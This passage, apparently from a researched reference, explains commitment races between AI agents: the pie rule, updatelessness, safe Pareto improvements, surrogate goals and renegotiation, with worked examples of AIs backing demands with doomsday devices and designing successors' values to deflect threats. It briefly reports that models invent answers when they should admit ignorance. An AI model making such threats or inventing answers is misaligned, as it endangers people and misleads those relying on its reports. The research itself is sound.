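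Friendly could promise not to demand more if Clippy joins, but Clippy would have to believe the promise. DiGiovanni points out that it is unusually hard to verify because it concerns what Friendly would have demanded if it had believed something else. He also suspects that Clippy shouldn't be so sure that Friendly will back down, though he says this needs a separate argument. So his objection shows that an agent with Clippy's beliefs has a reason to stay out, but not that the procedure will usually fail.

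### The pie rule

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* describes a rule that both sides can commit to before either looks at the other. Each decides what percentage of a pie to take. If the demands add up to more than 100, each side destroys whatever the other has taken beyond the share left for it. Each side then destroys another half point for every point its own share falls short of its demand.

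Suppose both demand 51. Each leaves the other 49 in the first stage. That is 2 points short of 51, so each destroys 1 point of the other's share, and both have 48. Now they are 3 points short, so each raises the total it destroys to 1.5 points, which leaves both with 47.5. The next steps give 47.25 and 47.125, and the process converges to 47.

The end state follows directly from the rule. If both demand *d* and end up with *x*, each has the 100 − *d* that the other left for it, minus half of the other's shortfall:

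*x* = (100 − *d*) − ½(*d* − *x*)

Doubling both sides gives 2*x* = 200 − 3*d* + *x*, so *x* = 200 − 3*d*.

| Each side demands | Each side ends with | Share of the pie destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 51 | 47 | 6 |
| 55 | 35 | 30 |
| 60 | 20 | 60 |
| 66⅔ or more | 0 | 100 |

A small misjudgement does limited damage, whereas any clash in Chicken brings the worst outcome for both sides. But the damage grows quickly: if each side asks for 60 per cent of the pie, 60 per cent of it is lost, and if each asks for two thirds or more, nothing is left.

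The additional punishment discourages each side from demanding more in the hope that the other will ask for less. Suppose B demands 50, and the two sides destroy only the direct overlap. A then gets 50 whether it demands 50 or 70, so it might as well demand 70 in case B turns out to be a "sucker" who asks for only 30. With the additional punishment, A's share is 200 − *a* − 2*b* when A demands *a* and B demands *b*, as long as the demands overlap and both sides still get something. If A demands 70 and B demands 50, A gets 30 and B gets 10. Demanding 70 is then better for A than demanding 50 only if A thinks B is more likely than not to be a sucker, leaving aside what the parties might do with an unclaimed remainder.

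Under this formula, for each additional point that A demands, A loses one point and B loses two. Yudkowsky's counteroffers have the same effect in the example above, so the pie rule is a version of his idea that doesn't require the parties to exchange offers. Both parties must still have adopted the rule. If one agent has instead committed to taking 90 per cent or burning everything, its opponent will get nothing by insisting on 50.

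According to the post, the flaw is that careful agents seem to gain by making an exception for this kind of agent and yielding to it, if it committed before it could foresee that they would. It would then get 90 in every encounter, while two careful agents who met would get 50 each.

This exception is hard to apply in practice, because a calculating agent has every reason to disguise itself as a naive one. A commenter under the post argued that this would undermine the exception. If most of the immovable agents one meets were created by schemers who hid the agents' origins, one should suspect all such agents and refuse to give in. Refusing takes away the schemers' reward, but it also leads to ruinous conflict with any agent that really did commit in ignorance.

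### Deciding from an earlier standpoint

Updatelessness is supposed to remove the reason for racing. Nobody gains by committing first against an updateless agent whose earlier policy was to stand firm. The agent also doesn't need to rush its own commitments, because it can later do whatever a wiser version of its past self would have wanted to commit to.

DiGiovanni thinks this may well prevent careless commitments, provided that agents can really decide this way and convince others that they do. He considers both large assumptions. In most situations it is better to use what one has learned, so an agent would have to overcome a strong habit in these cases and work out what would have looked best before it learned what it now knows. Other agents may doubt that it has done so.

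Even then, two updateless agents who ignore each other's demands are back in simultaneous Chicken. How dangerous this is depends on what a crash costs. Keep the other payoffs as they were (3 each if both swerve, 4 and 1 if only one dares), but let a crash be worth −*c*, and let *q* be a driver's credence that the other will swerve. Swerving is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*. Daring is worth 4*q* − *c*(1 − *q*). Daring is better when

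*q* > (1 + *c*) / (2 + *c*)

The threshold is 0.5 when *c* = 0, as in the original table, 0.9 when *c* = 8, and 0.99 when *c* = 98. Drivers therefore need more confidence to dare when a crash would be worse, which is a reason to expect worse conflicts to be rarer. But the threshold never reaches 1. If *c* = 8 and each driver is 95 per cent sure that the other will swerve, each values daring at 3.4 and swerving at 2.9, so both dare and both lose 8.

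If the drivers' beliefs about each other are accurate, the danger is much smaller. At *c* = 8 there is an equilibrium in which each driver swerves nine times in ten and correctly believes the other does the same, so they crash once in a hundred games. Updatelessness doesn't by itself make their beliefs accurate, because the drivers are using their earlier beliefs. The value of *c* also depends on what an agent cares about. For a war that humans would regard as the worst event in history, Clippy's *c* might be only 2, and then Clippy dares whenever it is more than 75 per cent confident that the other driver will swerve.

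A more flexible version tries to deal with the agent's ignorance at the earlier standpoint. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin point out that an agent with limited resources may not have thought of some possibilities, which is different from judging them unlikely. They also worry that commitment races could push early AIs into adopting an updateless policy while their awareness is still limited. When their open-minded agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it revises its original probabilities and checks whether its plan would still have been the best one under them.

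Suppose the AI that committed to Nash's solution, and so demands 50 of the 100 units, had never heard of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, under which it would get 33. When it learns of this solution, it estimates the probability it should originally have assigned to others insisting on it. If that probability is 40 per cent, demanding 50 was worth 0.6 × 50, or 30 (counting war as 0). Demanding 33 was worth 33, because agents insisting on either solution would have accepted that, so the AI lowers its demand. If the probability is 20 per cent, demanding 50 was worth 40, and the AI keeps its demand. Either way, it ignores the fact that the AI it now faces has demanded 67, so it doesn't reward that AI for having committed first.

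DiGiovanni accepts that this can help when a clash occurs only because someone overlooked another impartial solution. It doesn't help if each side considered the other's solution from the start and judged it unlikely, or if one side just wants more. A rival might also try to pass off a demand as a new possibility. The agent would then have to distinguish learning that something is possible from learning that someone is doing it, which could be difficult when the same message reveals both.

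In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) argues that, as far as anyone knows, there is probably no very satisfactory way to implement updatelessness. He also doesn't expect superintelligences to implement it automatically, or bargaining between them to improve drastically if they did. He reports that most of the researchers he knows to be involved agree. He is responding to people who say that some conflict won't be a problem because superintelligences will "just be Updateless".

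One difficulty is that an agent that keeps acting on its original beliefs gives up some of the benefits of learning. In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin and tells you that it landed tails. It asks you for $100 and says that it would have given you $10,000 if the coin had landed heads, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, so an updateless agent pays even though it now knows that the coin landed tails.

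*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024), on updateless decision theory, opens with an example that repeats the mugging on a single coin flip. By the agent's original probabilities, each new payment is as good a bet as the last, so an agent that never revises them keeps paying for a coin that it knows has landed tails. It would presumably want to stop at some point, but if it drops its original probabilities whenever following them would lose it money, it gives up the firmness that made updatelessness attractive. Demski defends the open-minded version as a way forward, with applications to alignment. Soto's critique drew on work he had done with Demski, so the two seem to disagree more about how promising the approach is than about whether there is a difficulty.

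### Would capable agents converge?

Both candidates would work much better if capable agents all ended up reasoning about bargaining in the same way. Yudkowsky thinks something like this will happen. He thinks commitment races occur only between agents who "act like idiots" when they meet someone who appears committed. He has long doubted that two perfectly rational superintelligences with full knowledge of each other would be stuck with mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and he recommends the same suspicion about commitment races. He is especially suspicious of any argument in which the less intelligent agent comes out ahead.

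He favours logical decision theories, which make this more concrete. An agent that follows one treats its choice as settling what every agent with the same decision procedure will choose. If both drivers in Chicken reason like this and know that they share a procedure, each can see that if it dares, the other will too and they will crash, so both swerve.

Even a small chance of such a link can change what agents do. Consider the drivers who were 95 per cent sure that the other would swerve, with a crash valued at −8. Suppose each now thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the other uses the same procedure and will make the same choice, and otherwise keeps the old estimate. The value of daring falls from 3.4 to about 2.8, while the value of swerving stays at about 2.9, so both swerve. If they had been 99 per cent sure, a chance of about 8 per cent would have been enough. This is a point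 in Yudkowsky's favour, because convergence can prevent some disasters even when it is far from complete. But the agents have to count such a link as a reason for acting, and agents who follow causal decision theory don't.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects the idea that such agents rely on commitments. He says that if a driver rescued him from the desert, he would pay the driver even after reaching safety, because when he imagines not paying, he imagines having been left to die. He also expects such agents to profit from cooperating without committing beforehand. Suppose a market will offer Alice and Bob one of two trades with equal probability. In one, Alice gains a million dollars and Bob loses a dollar, and in the other their roles are reversed. Soares expects them to accept whichever trade comes up. DiGiovanni replies that a causal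 decision theorist could commit to this policy beforehand. He adds that if Bob has not committed, we need a separate argument that Bob's decision and Alice's are linked.

The mathematician Andrew Critch thinks a civilisation does better to ask which norms would be acceptable to most of the civilisations that might reason about each other than to concentrate on stories in which one simulates and threatens another. He suggests that respect for boundaries, such as not entering someone's territory without consent, is a likely answer. He cites a result in logic, Payor's lemma, to show that agents can reason about each other's support for a norm without an endless regress of "I think that you think". But a proof that agents *can* agree on a norm doesn't settle which of several they should choose, and the two AIs with different ideas of bullying would still have to choose one. Critch also strongly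 suspects that these norms are not compelling enough for AI systems to discover and obey them automatically.

DiGiovanni grants that arbitrarily capable agents should converge on the best methods for many kinds of problem, but he doubts that this holds for bargaining, partly because agents may have to make high-stakes commitments long before they are that capable. He also distinguishes a decision theory from a decision procedure, which is the entire process by which an agent reaches a choice. The choices of two AIs that aspire to the same theory may be only weakly linked, because the AIs might model the situation differently, pay attention to different evidence about other agents, or use different shortcuts where exact calculation is impossible.

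He also argues that the best way to bargain depends on whom one meets, whereas in chess or engineering the world determines which methods work better. Suppose that 80 per cent of the agents an AI meets early on give way to a demand for 70 out of 100. Demanding 70 earns it 56 on average, more than the 50 it would get by asking for half. A second AI meets agents of whom only 20 per cent give way. Demanding 70 would earn it 14 on average, so it learns to ask for 50 and refuse anything less. Each has learned the right lesson from its experience, but when they meet, their demands add up to more than 100. Earlier low-stakes encounters could therefore teach capable agents incompatible ways of bargaining, unless they all had similar encounters or allow for the narrowness of their own experience.

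DiGiovanni sees no clear competitive pressure towards more cooperative decision theories, because agents with other theories can copy the profitable behaviour by committing to it. Some training methods may even favour less cooperative theories. He cites Bell and colleagues (2021), who show that under some assumptions a common type of reinforcement learning can settle only on policies that still look best once the agent has adopted them. In Newcomb's problem this means taking both boxes. The result concerns particular learning algorithms, so it is only weak evidence about how a superintelligence would reason after reflection.

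He also thinks an agent may have a reason to break the link. If it can choose independently of the other side and is confident that the other side will concede, it does better by making a high demand. The drivers with the 5 per cent link swerved because each thought that daring would make a crash more likely. A driver who made sure that its decision was independent of the other's would go back to daring.

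Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, is less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists, even in theory. He has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and says that others all seem to be stuck in roughly the same place. Yudkowsky described what he would do in one particular game, and Dai doesn't know how to generalise that into a decision theory, even informally. He finds it just as plausible that the best anyone can do is try to win the races by being as clever as possible, or use some messy mixture of racing and trading. Yudkowsky replied that he too sees a basic structural issue that he doesn't know how to resolve. He had meant to describe properties that a solution should have, and did not claim to know how to derive one.

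That exchange narrows the disagreement considerably, because Yudkowsky is confident that the naive picture of commitment races is wrong but doesn't claim to have the correct one. Anyone who relies on a superintelligence to solve the problem is counting on it to discover a theory that may not exist.

Kokotajlo suggests that the solution might not look like a decision theory. He can imagine every simple algorithm of the usual sort doing worse among many diverse agents than an ordinary sensible person would. He would also consider messier designs, such as an agent that refuses any deal it recognises as exploitation and can improve its idea of exploitation as it learns. Such an agent could avoid thinking in detail about what its adversaries might commit to until it had found a good way to bargain. He expects AIs to handle these matters better than humans do.

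DiGiovanni answers that refusing to be exploited deters only agents who respond to the refusal. Others may have adopted an equally firm rule against compromise, for much the same reasons. Kokotajlo agrees that an agent that can't be exploited can still get hurt. Both expect such ruinous commitments to be uncommon, but neither thinks that is reason enough to dismiss the problem. DiGiovanni says safe Pareto improvements are the closest thing he knows to a way for greater capability to solve bargaining problems, though he doesn't consider them a sure solution. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.

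## Reducing the cost of conflict without agreeing on fairness

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) requires less of the parties than the fair-demand rule or updatelessness does. They can keep their incompatible demands and don't have to agree about what is fair. They only have to arrange beforehand for a conflict to do less harm.

Suppose two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource, and neither can see the other's commitment until both are in force. Either AI could try to avoid conflict by adding a clause that withdraws its demand if the two clash, but an opponent who knew about the clause could demand as much as it liked and wait for the withdrawal. This example comes from DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in April 2026 by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a group that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AIs.

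One alternative in the agenda is simulated conflict. The AIs bargain exactly as they would have otherwise, but if they fail to agree, they honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Single combat between champions is a rough human precedent. In the earlier example of two powers contesting 100 units, suppose A puts its chance of winning at 80 per cent and B puts its own at 70 per cent. A real war would destroy 20 units, so they expect 64 and 56 units from fighting, and no division can satisfy both. A simulated war would spare those 20 units, so they expect 80 and 70 from it and both prefer it. At least one of them is overconfident. They don't have to settle which, but they do have to trust the simulation.

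### What makes an improvement safe

Judging whether a deal is a Pareto improvement normally requires knowing what would have happened without it. Bargainers often disagree about that or have reasons to hide what they expect. An SPI improves on every outcome they might have reached, so they don't need to establish which one it would have been.

In the agenda's definition, each agent follows a program, meaning a commitment that can depend on the other agents' programs. Write *p* for the list of everyone's programs and *U*ᵢ(*p*) for agent *i*'s payoff when they all follow them. An SPI is a transformation *f* of the programs such that

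*U*ᵢ(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *U*ᵢ(*p*) for every agent *i* and every *p* in *P*,

where *P* is the set of programs the agents might have used. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, also require that someone does strictly better in at least one case, which rules out a transformation that changes nothing.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced SPIs in 2022 for a narrower setting, in which players delegate a game to representatives and can't assign probabilities to how the representatives will play it. The players can give the representatives a different game by changing the payoffs the representatives pursue. In the agenda's terms, *P* contains pairs (*G*, Π), where *G* is the true game and Π is a way of playing any game. The transformation replaces *G* with a new game and leaves Π unchanged.

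This requires two assumptions about Π. Representatives never choose an option if another does better whatever the other players do, and they play games with the same structure in the same way. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a game of Chicken to show how much follows from these assumptions. In this game, player B has a third option, conceding everything, which gives A 8 and B 0. B never concedes everything because swerving is always better for B.

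| | Original game | New game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In the new game, each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and both have committed to produce the payoffs in the right-hand column. If A writes "dare" and B writes "swerve", B concedes everything and A gives B 3 of its payoff of 8. If both write "dare", they draw lots and actually crash with probability 5/12.

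Each payoff *v* in the original game has become 0.5*v* + 2.5. This change doesn't affect which choices are attractive, so the players have no reason to play the new game differently. Every outcome is at least as good for both as in the original. Suppose each is sure that it will dare and the other will swerve. Both expect 5, but no outcome is worth more than 8 in total, so they can't agree on one that gives both what they expect. Still, neither has a reason to object to the new game. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends this kind of inference to any choice between games whose results nobody can predict.

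### A surrogate goal

A surrogate goal is a harmless extra goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the agent originally valued. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann calls the new goal a "honeypot".

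Suppose A looks after a city, and B threatens to destroy the city's power grid unless A pays 20 units. Before the threat, A designed a successor that also hates anyone building a certain useless tower in the desert, and would pay as readily to prevent the tower as to protect the grid. Building the tower costs B slightly less than attacking the grid.

| | A, by its original goals | B |
|---|---|---|
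| A pays | −20 | 20 |
| A refuses and B destroys the grid | −100 | −10 |
| A refuses and B builds the tower | 0 | −9 |

Suppose A pays 70 per cent of the time and B always carries out its threat if A refuses. Without the surrogate goal, B expects 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10, or 11, and A expects −14 − 30, or −44. If B threatens to build the tower instead, B expects 14 − 2.7, or 11.3, and A expects only the −14 from paying, because nobody in the city minds the tower. B receives the money just as often and loses a little less when A refuses, so it has a reason to switch threats and almost no reason to change its demand.

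A doesn't have to alter its successor's values so broadly. The successor only has to be as likely to give in to a threat to build the tower as to an equally credible threat against the grid, a property DiGiovanni calls concession equivalence. But B has to believe that the successor has this property. If B thinks A would pay only 65 per cent of the time to prevent the tower, it expects to gain 13 − 3.15, or 9.85, from threatening to build it, and goes back to threatening the grid. A could offset B's doubts by choosing a tower that costs only 5 to build, since B would then expect 11.25.

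The drawback is that a cheaper threat puts B in a stronger position. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) analyses this with the Nash bargaining solution. Suppose that carrying out the threat costs A *T* and B *C*, and that α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how credible the threat is. If A pays *R* to settle, A gains α*T* − *R* compared with no settlement, and B gains α*C* + *R*. The product of the two gains is largest when

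*R* = α(*T* − *C*) / 2

With *T* = 100, *C* = 10 and α = 4/9, A pays 20. If *C* falls to 9, A pays 20.2, and if it falls to 1, A pays 22. These amounts are small next to a loss of 100, but A may not know what the original threat would cost B. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists such private information as one of two key obstacles. If B can destroy the grid at a cost of 5 and A doesn't know this, B will ignore a tower that costs 9 to destroy. B would threaten the tower instead if destroying it cost 1, but then A would pay more to every other threatener, and some who would not have found the grid worth threatening may threaten the tower.

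### Renegotiating after a clash

Programs that can read each other's code can also renegotiate. Each renegotiation program has a default way of bargaining. If two of them meet and their defaults lead to conflict, each proposes an outcome that is better for both. If the proposals match, they carry out that outcome. Otherwise, they keep to their defaults.

In the agenda's example, A and B are negotiating over the values of a powerful successor AI. A demands a half share. B demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. With renegotiation, each makes the same demand as before, but if the demands clash, both try to seize control without any doomsday device. If each percentage point is worth one unit, the device would leave each side with −100, and A expects 15 units from the struggle for control while B expects 45, then renegotiation raises A's expected payoff from −100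 to 15 and B's from −100 to 45. Neither side lowers its demand.

DiGiovanni and colleagues show why an agent would want to include such a clause. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, or proposes something different, both fall back on their defaults, as they would have without the clause. If the proposals match, both do better. The clause can therefore only help, as long as other programs don't treat an agent worse for having it. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that the agents are certain they won't be treated worse.

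But the parties may disagree about what to propose. Suppose two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to principal 1 and 1 to principal 2, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the principals don't meet, both get 0. Each assistant insists on its own principal's favourite slot, so the principals don't meet. If each assistant then proposes that same slot as the improvement, they still disagree. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem.

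DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution, in which each program specifies a set of outcomes it would accept and a rule selects an efficient one from the overlap. Assistant 1 can specify the first slot and every outcome that is no better for either side, and assistant 2 can do the same with the second slot. The best outcome the sets share is the third slot, which gives each principal a payoff of 1.

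In general, each agent is sure of at least the lowest payoff it receives in any efficient outcome. If *E* is the set of efficient outcomes, agent *i* gets at least

min *u*ᵢ(*a*), taken over all *a* in *E*.

The list of these payoffs is called the Pareto meet minimum. It gives each side no more than it could have had by surrendering completely, so an agent that offers it as a fallback isn't rewarding the other side for being aggressive. The proof shows that agents never expect to lose by widening their sets this far. It then assumes that they widen them when they have nothing to lose.

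How much this guarantee helps depends on the conflict. When two agents divide 100 units, each is guaranteed only 0, because one efficient outcome gives everything to the other side. That doesn't help if a clash only destroys the 100 units, since each side would get 0 anyway. If each side also loses another 100 in a clash, the guarantee helps a great deal, because neither ends up below 0. The paper also proves that agents can't always be guaranteed more than this minimum.

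The result depends on what the agents believe and can check. It assumes that they choose their programs independently and are certain that nobody will punish them for renegotiating or for widening their sets. The agenda's defense of the assumption about punishment is roughly that if A offers its fallback only to agents that don't bargain harder against users of SPIs, B would lose the fallback by doing so. But B might set its demands by a crude test, such as whether A uses SPIs at all. DiGiovanni also reports that the published algorithm offers the fallback unconditionally, which makes it exploitable. He thinks this is easy to fix but hasn't confirmed it formally.

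The agents must also be able to verify how each other's programs would have responded to different programs. Otherwise, A can't tell whether B is demanding more because A agreed to renegotiate. DiGiovanni suggests that a surrogate goal might avoid this problem, since others would only need to verify that the AI has the goal and that its makers have fully delegated the bargaining to it.

### Commitments that outsiders can check

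Requiring access to another agent's code is demanding. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments that others can verify afterwards from the players' actions. Courts could enforce these commitments, or the players could keep them to protect their reputations. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a given game has an SPI of each type. A "token game", like the written version of Chicken above, is one in which the players' moves have no effect until the players commit to act on the result.

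| What the players commit to | Deciding whether an SPI exists |
|---|---|
| Not taking certain actions | NP-complete |
| Acting on a token game, with lotteries allowed | Polynomial time |
| Acting on a token game, without lotteries | Polynomial time for a fixed number of players, but NP-complete for some compactly described games |
| One player acting on its own revealed default | NP-hard |
| All players acting jointly on their revealed defaults | One exists whenever an inefficient outcome is still possible |

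"Polynomial time" means that the work grows at a manageable rate as games get larger. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete or NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Even checking whether one particular promise not to take certain actions is an SPI is as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure, which also has no known polynomial-time method. These results show that greater intelligence may not always be enough to find an SPI, although an agent could look for the easier types. But they are about the worst cases among arbitrarily large games, so the negotiations that matter may not be hard.

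Token games cannot always make conflict less harmful. In the game of Chicken at the start of this reference, swerving together is already efficient, so a token game has to leave it at 3 each. A rescaling that keeps the 3 unchanged can raise the 0 for a crash only by lowering the 4 for a driver who dares alone, and that driver would object. But if both drivers can reveal what they would have done, they can agree to replace only the crash, which is how renegotiation works.

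Token games become more useful when the players can make other commitments too. In their later paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld let players destroy some of their own payoff, pay each other, or sell an outsider a contract that depends on the result. Selling contracts makes an SPI possible in almost any game where the players' interests aren't completely opposed. In experiments on randomly generated games, these additions produced SPIs more often than earlier methods, and the SPIs were larger, especially when the players could pay each other. Random games may not resemble real negotiations, so we can use the results to compare the methods, but not to estimate how often real opponents would have an SPI available.

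### The temptation to demand more

An SPI makes everyone better off than they would have been without it, if their demands stay the same. But when conflict does less damage, agents may change their demands, just as insured people may take more risks. DiGiovanni made a similar objection to Yudkowsky's counteroffers.

In the negotiation over the successor's values, suppose B thinks that A would certainly accept an even split and has a 70 per cent chance of giving in to a demand for 80. If a refusal triggers the doomsday device, demanding 80 has an expected value for B of 0.7 × 80 − 0.3 × 100 = 26, so B asks for 50 and A accepts. With renegotiation, a refusal leaves B with 45 instead of −100. The expected value of demanding 80 rises to 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 45 = 69.5, so B demands 80. A then gets 20 if it gives in and 15 if it doesn't, compared with 50 without renegotiation. If A can foresee this,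 it will refuse to take part in renegotiation.

A might therefore insist on some assurance about how B sets its demands. DiGiovanni describes two possible assurances. One is participation independence, which means that B demands the same as it would have if A hadn't taken part. A then can't weaken its position by agreeing to take part. In the setting of the 2024 paper, this condition and the assumptions about beliefs are enough for agents to prefer taking part.

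Foreknowledge independence is stricter. B has to demand what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that A wouldn't take part. Suppose B must fix its demand before it learns A's decision, and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that A will take part. A refusal is then worth 0.9 × 45 − 0.1 × 100, or 30.5, to B on average, and demanding 80 is worth about 65. B demands 80 whether or not A takes part, so it satisfies participation independence. But B would have demanded 50 if it had known that A would stay out, so it violates foreknowledge independence. Given B's demand, A is better off taking part than staying out, but it would have done better if renegotiation hadn't existed.

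DiGiovanni says the argument for requiring foreknowledge independence is less clear, though some SPI researchers consider it important. One advantage is that it protects agents who never adopt SPIs. In the example, B demands 80, backed by the doomsday device, only because it expects renegotiation. If A doesn't adopt the SPI, it still faces that demand. With foreknowledge independence, B would have demanded 50.

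### The order of commitments

Even an SPI that nobody exploits may not be the best choice. Oesterheld calls this a gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and SPIs. In his framework with Conitzer, an SPI improves on each agent's default strategy, but the agents may have other options. With the surrogate goal, A expected −14 instead of −44. But if A had committed never to pay anyone, and B had known this and so made no threat, A would have got 0. The surrogate goal's advantage over the default gives A no reason to prefer it to this commitment.

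DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close the gap by defining SPIs over any set of programs, so that "never pay" can be the default to which an agent adds a renegotiation clause. Oesterheld discusses splitting the decision in two, so that A first adopts the surrogate goal and only then decides how to respond to threats. The surrogate goal is then an improvement whatever policy A's successor chooses. If the successor decides never to pay and B carries out the threat anyway, B builds the tower, and the city loses nothing instead of 100.

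Surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before they make any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has the surrogate goal cares about the tower, so it has a reason not to provoke threats. An agent that sets its demands first, knowing that it will adopt the surrogate goal afterwards, expects the original goal to be safe and so risks little by being stubborn. B then has little reason to accept the tower as a substitute and may well threaten the grid. DiGiovanni leaves open whether surrogate goals must come first, but thinks this is more likely if counterparts insist on foreknowledge independence.

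If the claim is true, a superintelligence whose predecessors had already fixed its demands would come too late to use surrogate goals. A simple rule against AIs changing their own values could also prevent their use. It is less clear whether renegotiation depends as much on order. The published proof assumes that agents commit independently. DiGiovanni says unpublished work suggests that the main argument holds without this assumption, but he wants to check this, since an agent that announces its commitment first may influence what the others choose.

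CLR nevertheless expects that AIs will probably use SPIs by default, though its agenda calls this "arguably not overwhelmingly likely". AIs or the people directing them might close off the option by mistake, and general progress in AI may not bring careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. DiGiovanni has begun testing current models for such mistakes (*Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning*, 2026). In its *Summer Update 2026*, CLR reports progress on the agenda but says it has very few people to work on it.

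## Whether general competence extends to these problems

The second assumption is that a superintelligence would find a good way of handling commitment races if one exists. This may seem true by definition, since a system much more capable than humans in practically every field is presumably better at bargaining theory too. It would be strange if an AI could outdo every laboratory in the world at chemistry but could not outdo the small group of people who write about commitment races.

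The definition is weaker than it seems because it only compares the AI with humans. If the best human researchers would pick a safe way of bargaining 30 per cent of the time and the AI would pick one 70 per cent of the time, the AI would be far better than they are but would still fail three times in ten.

The AI that faces the first high-stakes bargain may also not fit the definition. It might reach that position through skill at engineering, hacking or running a business, none of which requires understanding commitment races. DiGiovanni, in his reply to the reader who wanted to leave these problems to AIs, described commitment races as subtle and as unfamiliar to a general intelligence that hasn't reflected on them. He also argued that an AI may be good at solving problems alone, or at helping parties with a common goal to cooperate, without being good at bargaining with a rival.

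AI agents are already beginning to deal with one another. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic says real-world interactions between them will soon increase, and expects some institutions to consist only of agents because agents are faster or cheaper. Most of these dealings will presumably have low stakes, but the agents won't be superintelligent and will rely on whatever understanding of bargaining they have.

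A supporter of deferral can reply that abilities usually go together, so an AI good enough at engineering to be dangerous would probably also be good at bargaining theory, even if nobody had trained it for that. Anyone who rejects this reply needs a reason to think that the AI's ability in bargaining theory in particular would lag behind its other abilities.

### Why this field may lag

Much of language models' recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from training on tasks with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a program marks the attempts that succeeded, and training makes the reasoning that led to them more likely. Nobody knows how to write such a program for a question like "should an agent make an exception for a rival that committed in ignorance?"

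Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call questions of this kind conceptual, meaning that we have no realistic access to the true answer and no widely accepted method for settling the question, but can make progress by considering arguments. They point out that many subjects mix conceptual questions with others. For example, whether a set of voting axioms is consistent is a mathematical question, but what counts as a fair equilibrium in a game with several is a conceptual one.

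Research on SPIs is mixed in the same way. A program could in principle check Sauerberg and Oesterheld's proofs about how hard it is to find an SPI, but not whether real AIs will behave as the theorems assume. An AI might therefore become excellent at proving theorems about bargaining but remain mediocre at judging which of them apply to its own situation.

Developers could use human ratings instead of a program, but then the model learns to produce whatever the raters approve of. Cooper and colleagues say that training a model harder to please its users may worsen its judgement. They add that safety training could weaken models' ability to question widely accepted ideas, which is essential in philosophy.

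Unlike most of philosophy, bargaining has results that can be scored. AIs can play millions of bargaining games against each other, and training can reward the ones that gain the most. They would learn something from this, but a strategy's score depends on the opponents, so the training shows which strategies work against those particular opponents.

Suppose an AI can ask for 50 of 100 units, which everyone accepts, or for 70, which some counterparts refuse. A refusal costs each side 100. If a share *s* of counterparts gives way, asking for 70 is worth

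70*s* − 100(1 − *s*),

which is more than 50 only if *s* is above 88 per cent. Suppose the true share is 80 per cent, so that asking for 70 is worth just 36. If the AI has seen 20 such encounters, there is about a one in five chance that at least 18 of the counterparts gave way. It would then estimate the share at 90 per cent or more and make the wrong demand, without having made any mistake in its reasoning. A larger sample would help if the counterparts stayed the same, but they are learning too. And nobody can collect a large sample of encounters in which a refusal means a catastrophic war.

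Real counterparts are also hard to predict. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) study agents that negotiate with strangers, such as a buyer's bot facing an unknown seller. The agent cannot see the other side's language model, instructions or fallback rules, so it has to predict the other side's next decision from a few earlier interactions. Work listed by MATS, a research programme for people entering AI safety, addresses a related problem with a method that forecasts how a language model will behave in new scenarios after seeing it in five to ten others. On average, the method accounts for about half of the variation in behaviour. That is useful for assessing risks before a model's release, but it leaves a lot of room for two agents to misjudge how firmly the other will hold its position.

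Training data may also be scarce. Few people have written about commitment races, and they disagree. There is also no record of how AIs that made irrevocable commitments fared against one another, so a model can't learn from such cases the way it can from a million games of chess.

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), a group of psychologists and computer scientists, describe a similar but more general gap in *Imagining and building wise machines*. They argue that AI has become smarter without becoming correspondingly wiser. By wisdom they mean the ability to manage problems that are hard to solve by calculation, for instance because nobody can list the possible outcomes, the situation keeps changing, or it is far outside anyone's experience. Commitment races between AIs seem to have all of these features.

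People handle such problems partly with rules of thumb, and partly by noticing when a rule doesn't apply, when a problem is beyond them, and when someone else knows better. Johnson and colleagues think current AI is especially weak at noticing these things. They cite evidence that models often invent an answer when they should admit ignorance, and have trouble judging how strong their evidence is. This weakness matters because an AI that knew it didn't understand commitment races could often avoid disaster by declining to make binding commitments, even if it didn't know the solution.

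### Tests of decision theory and argument

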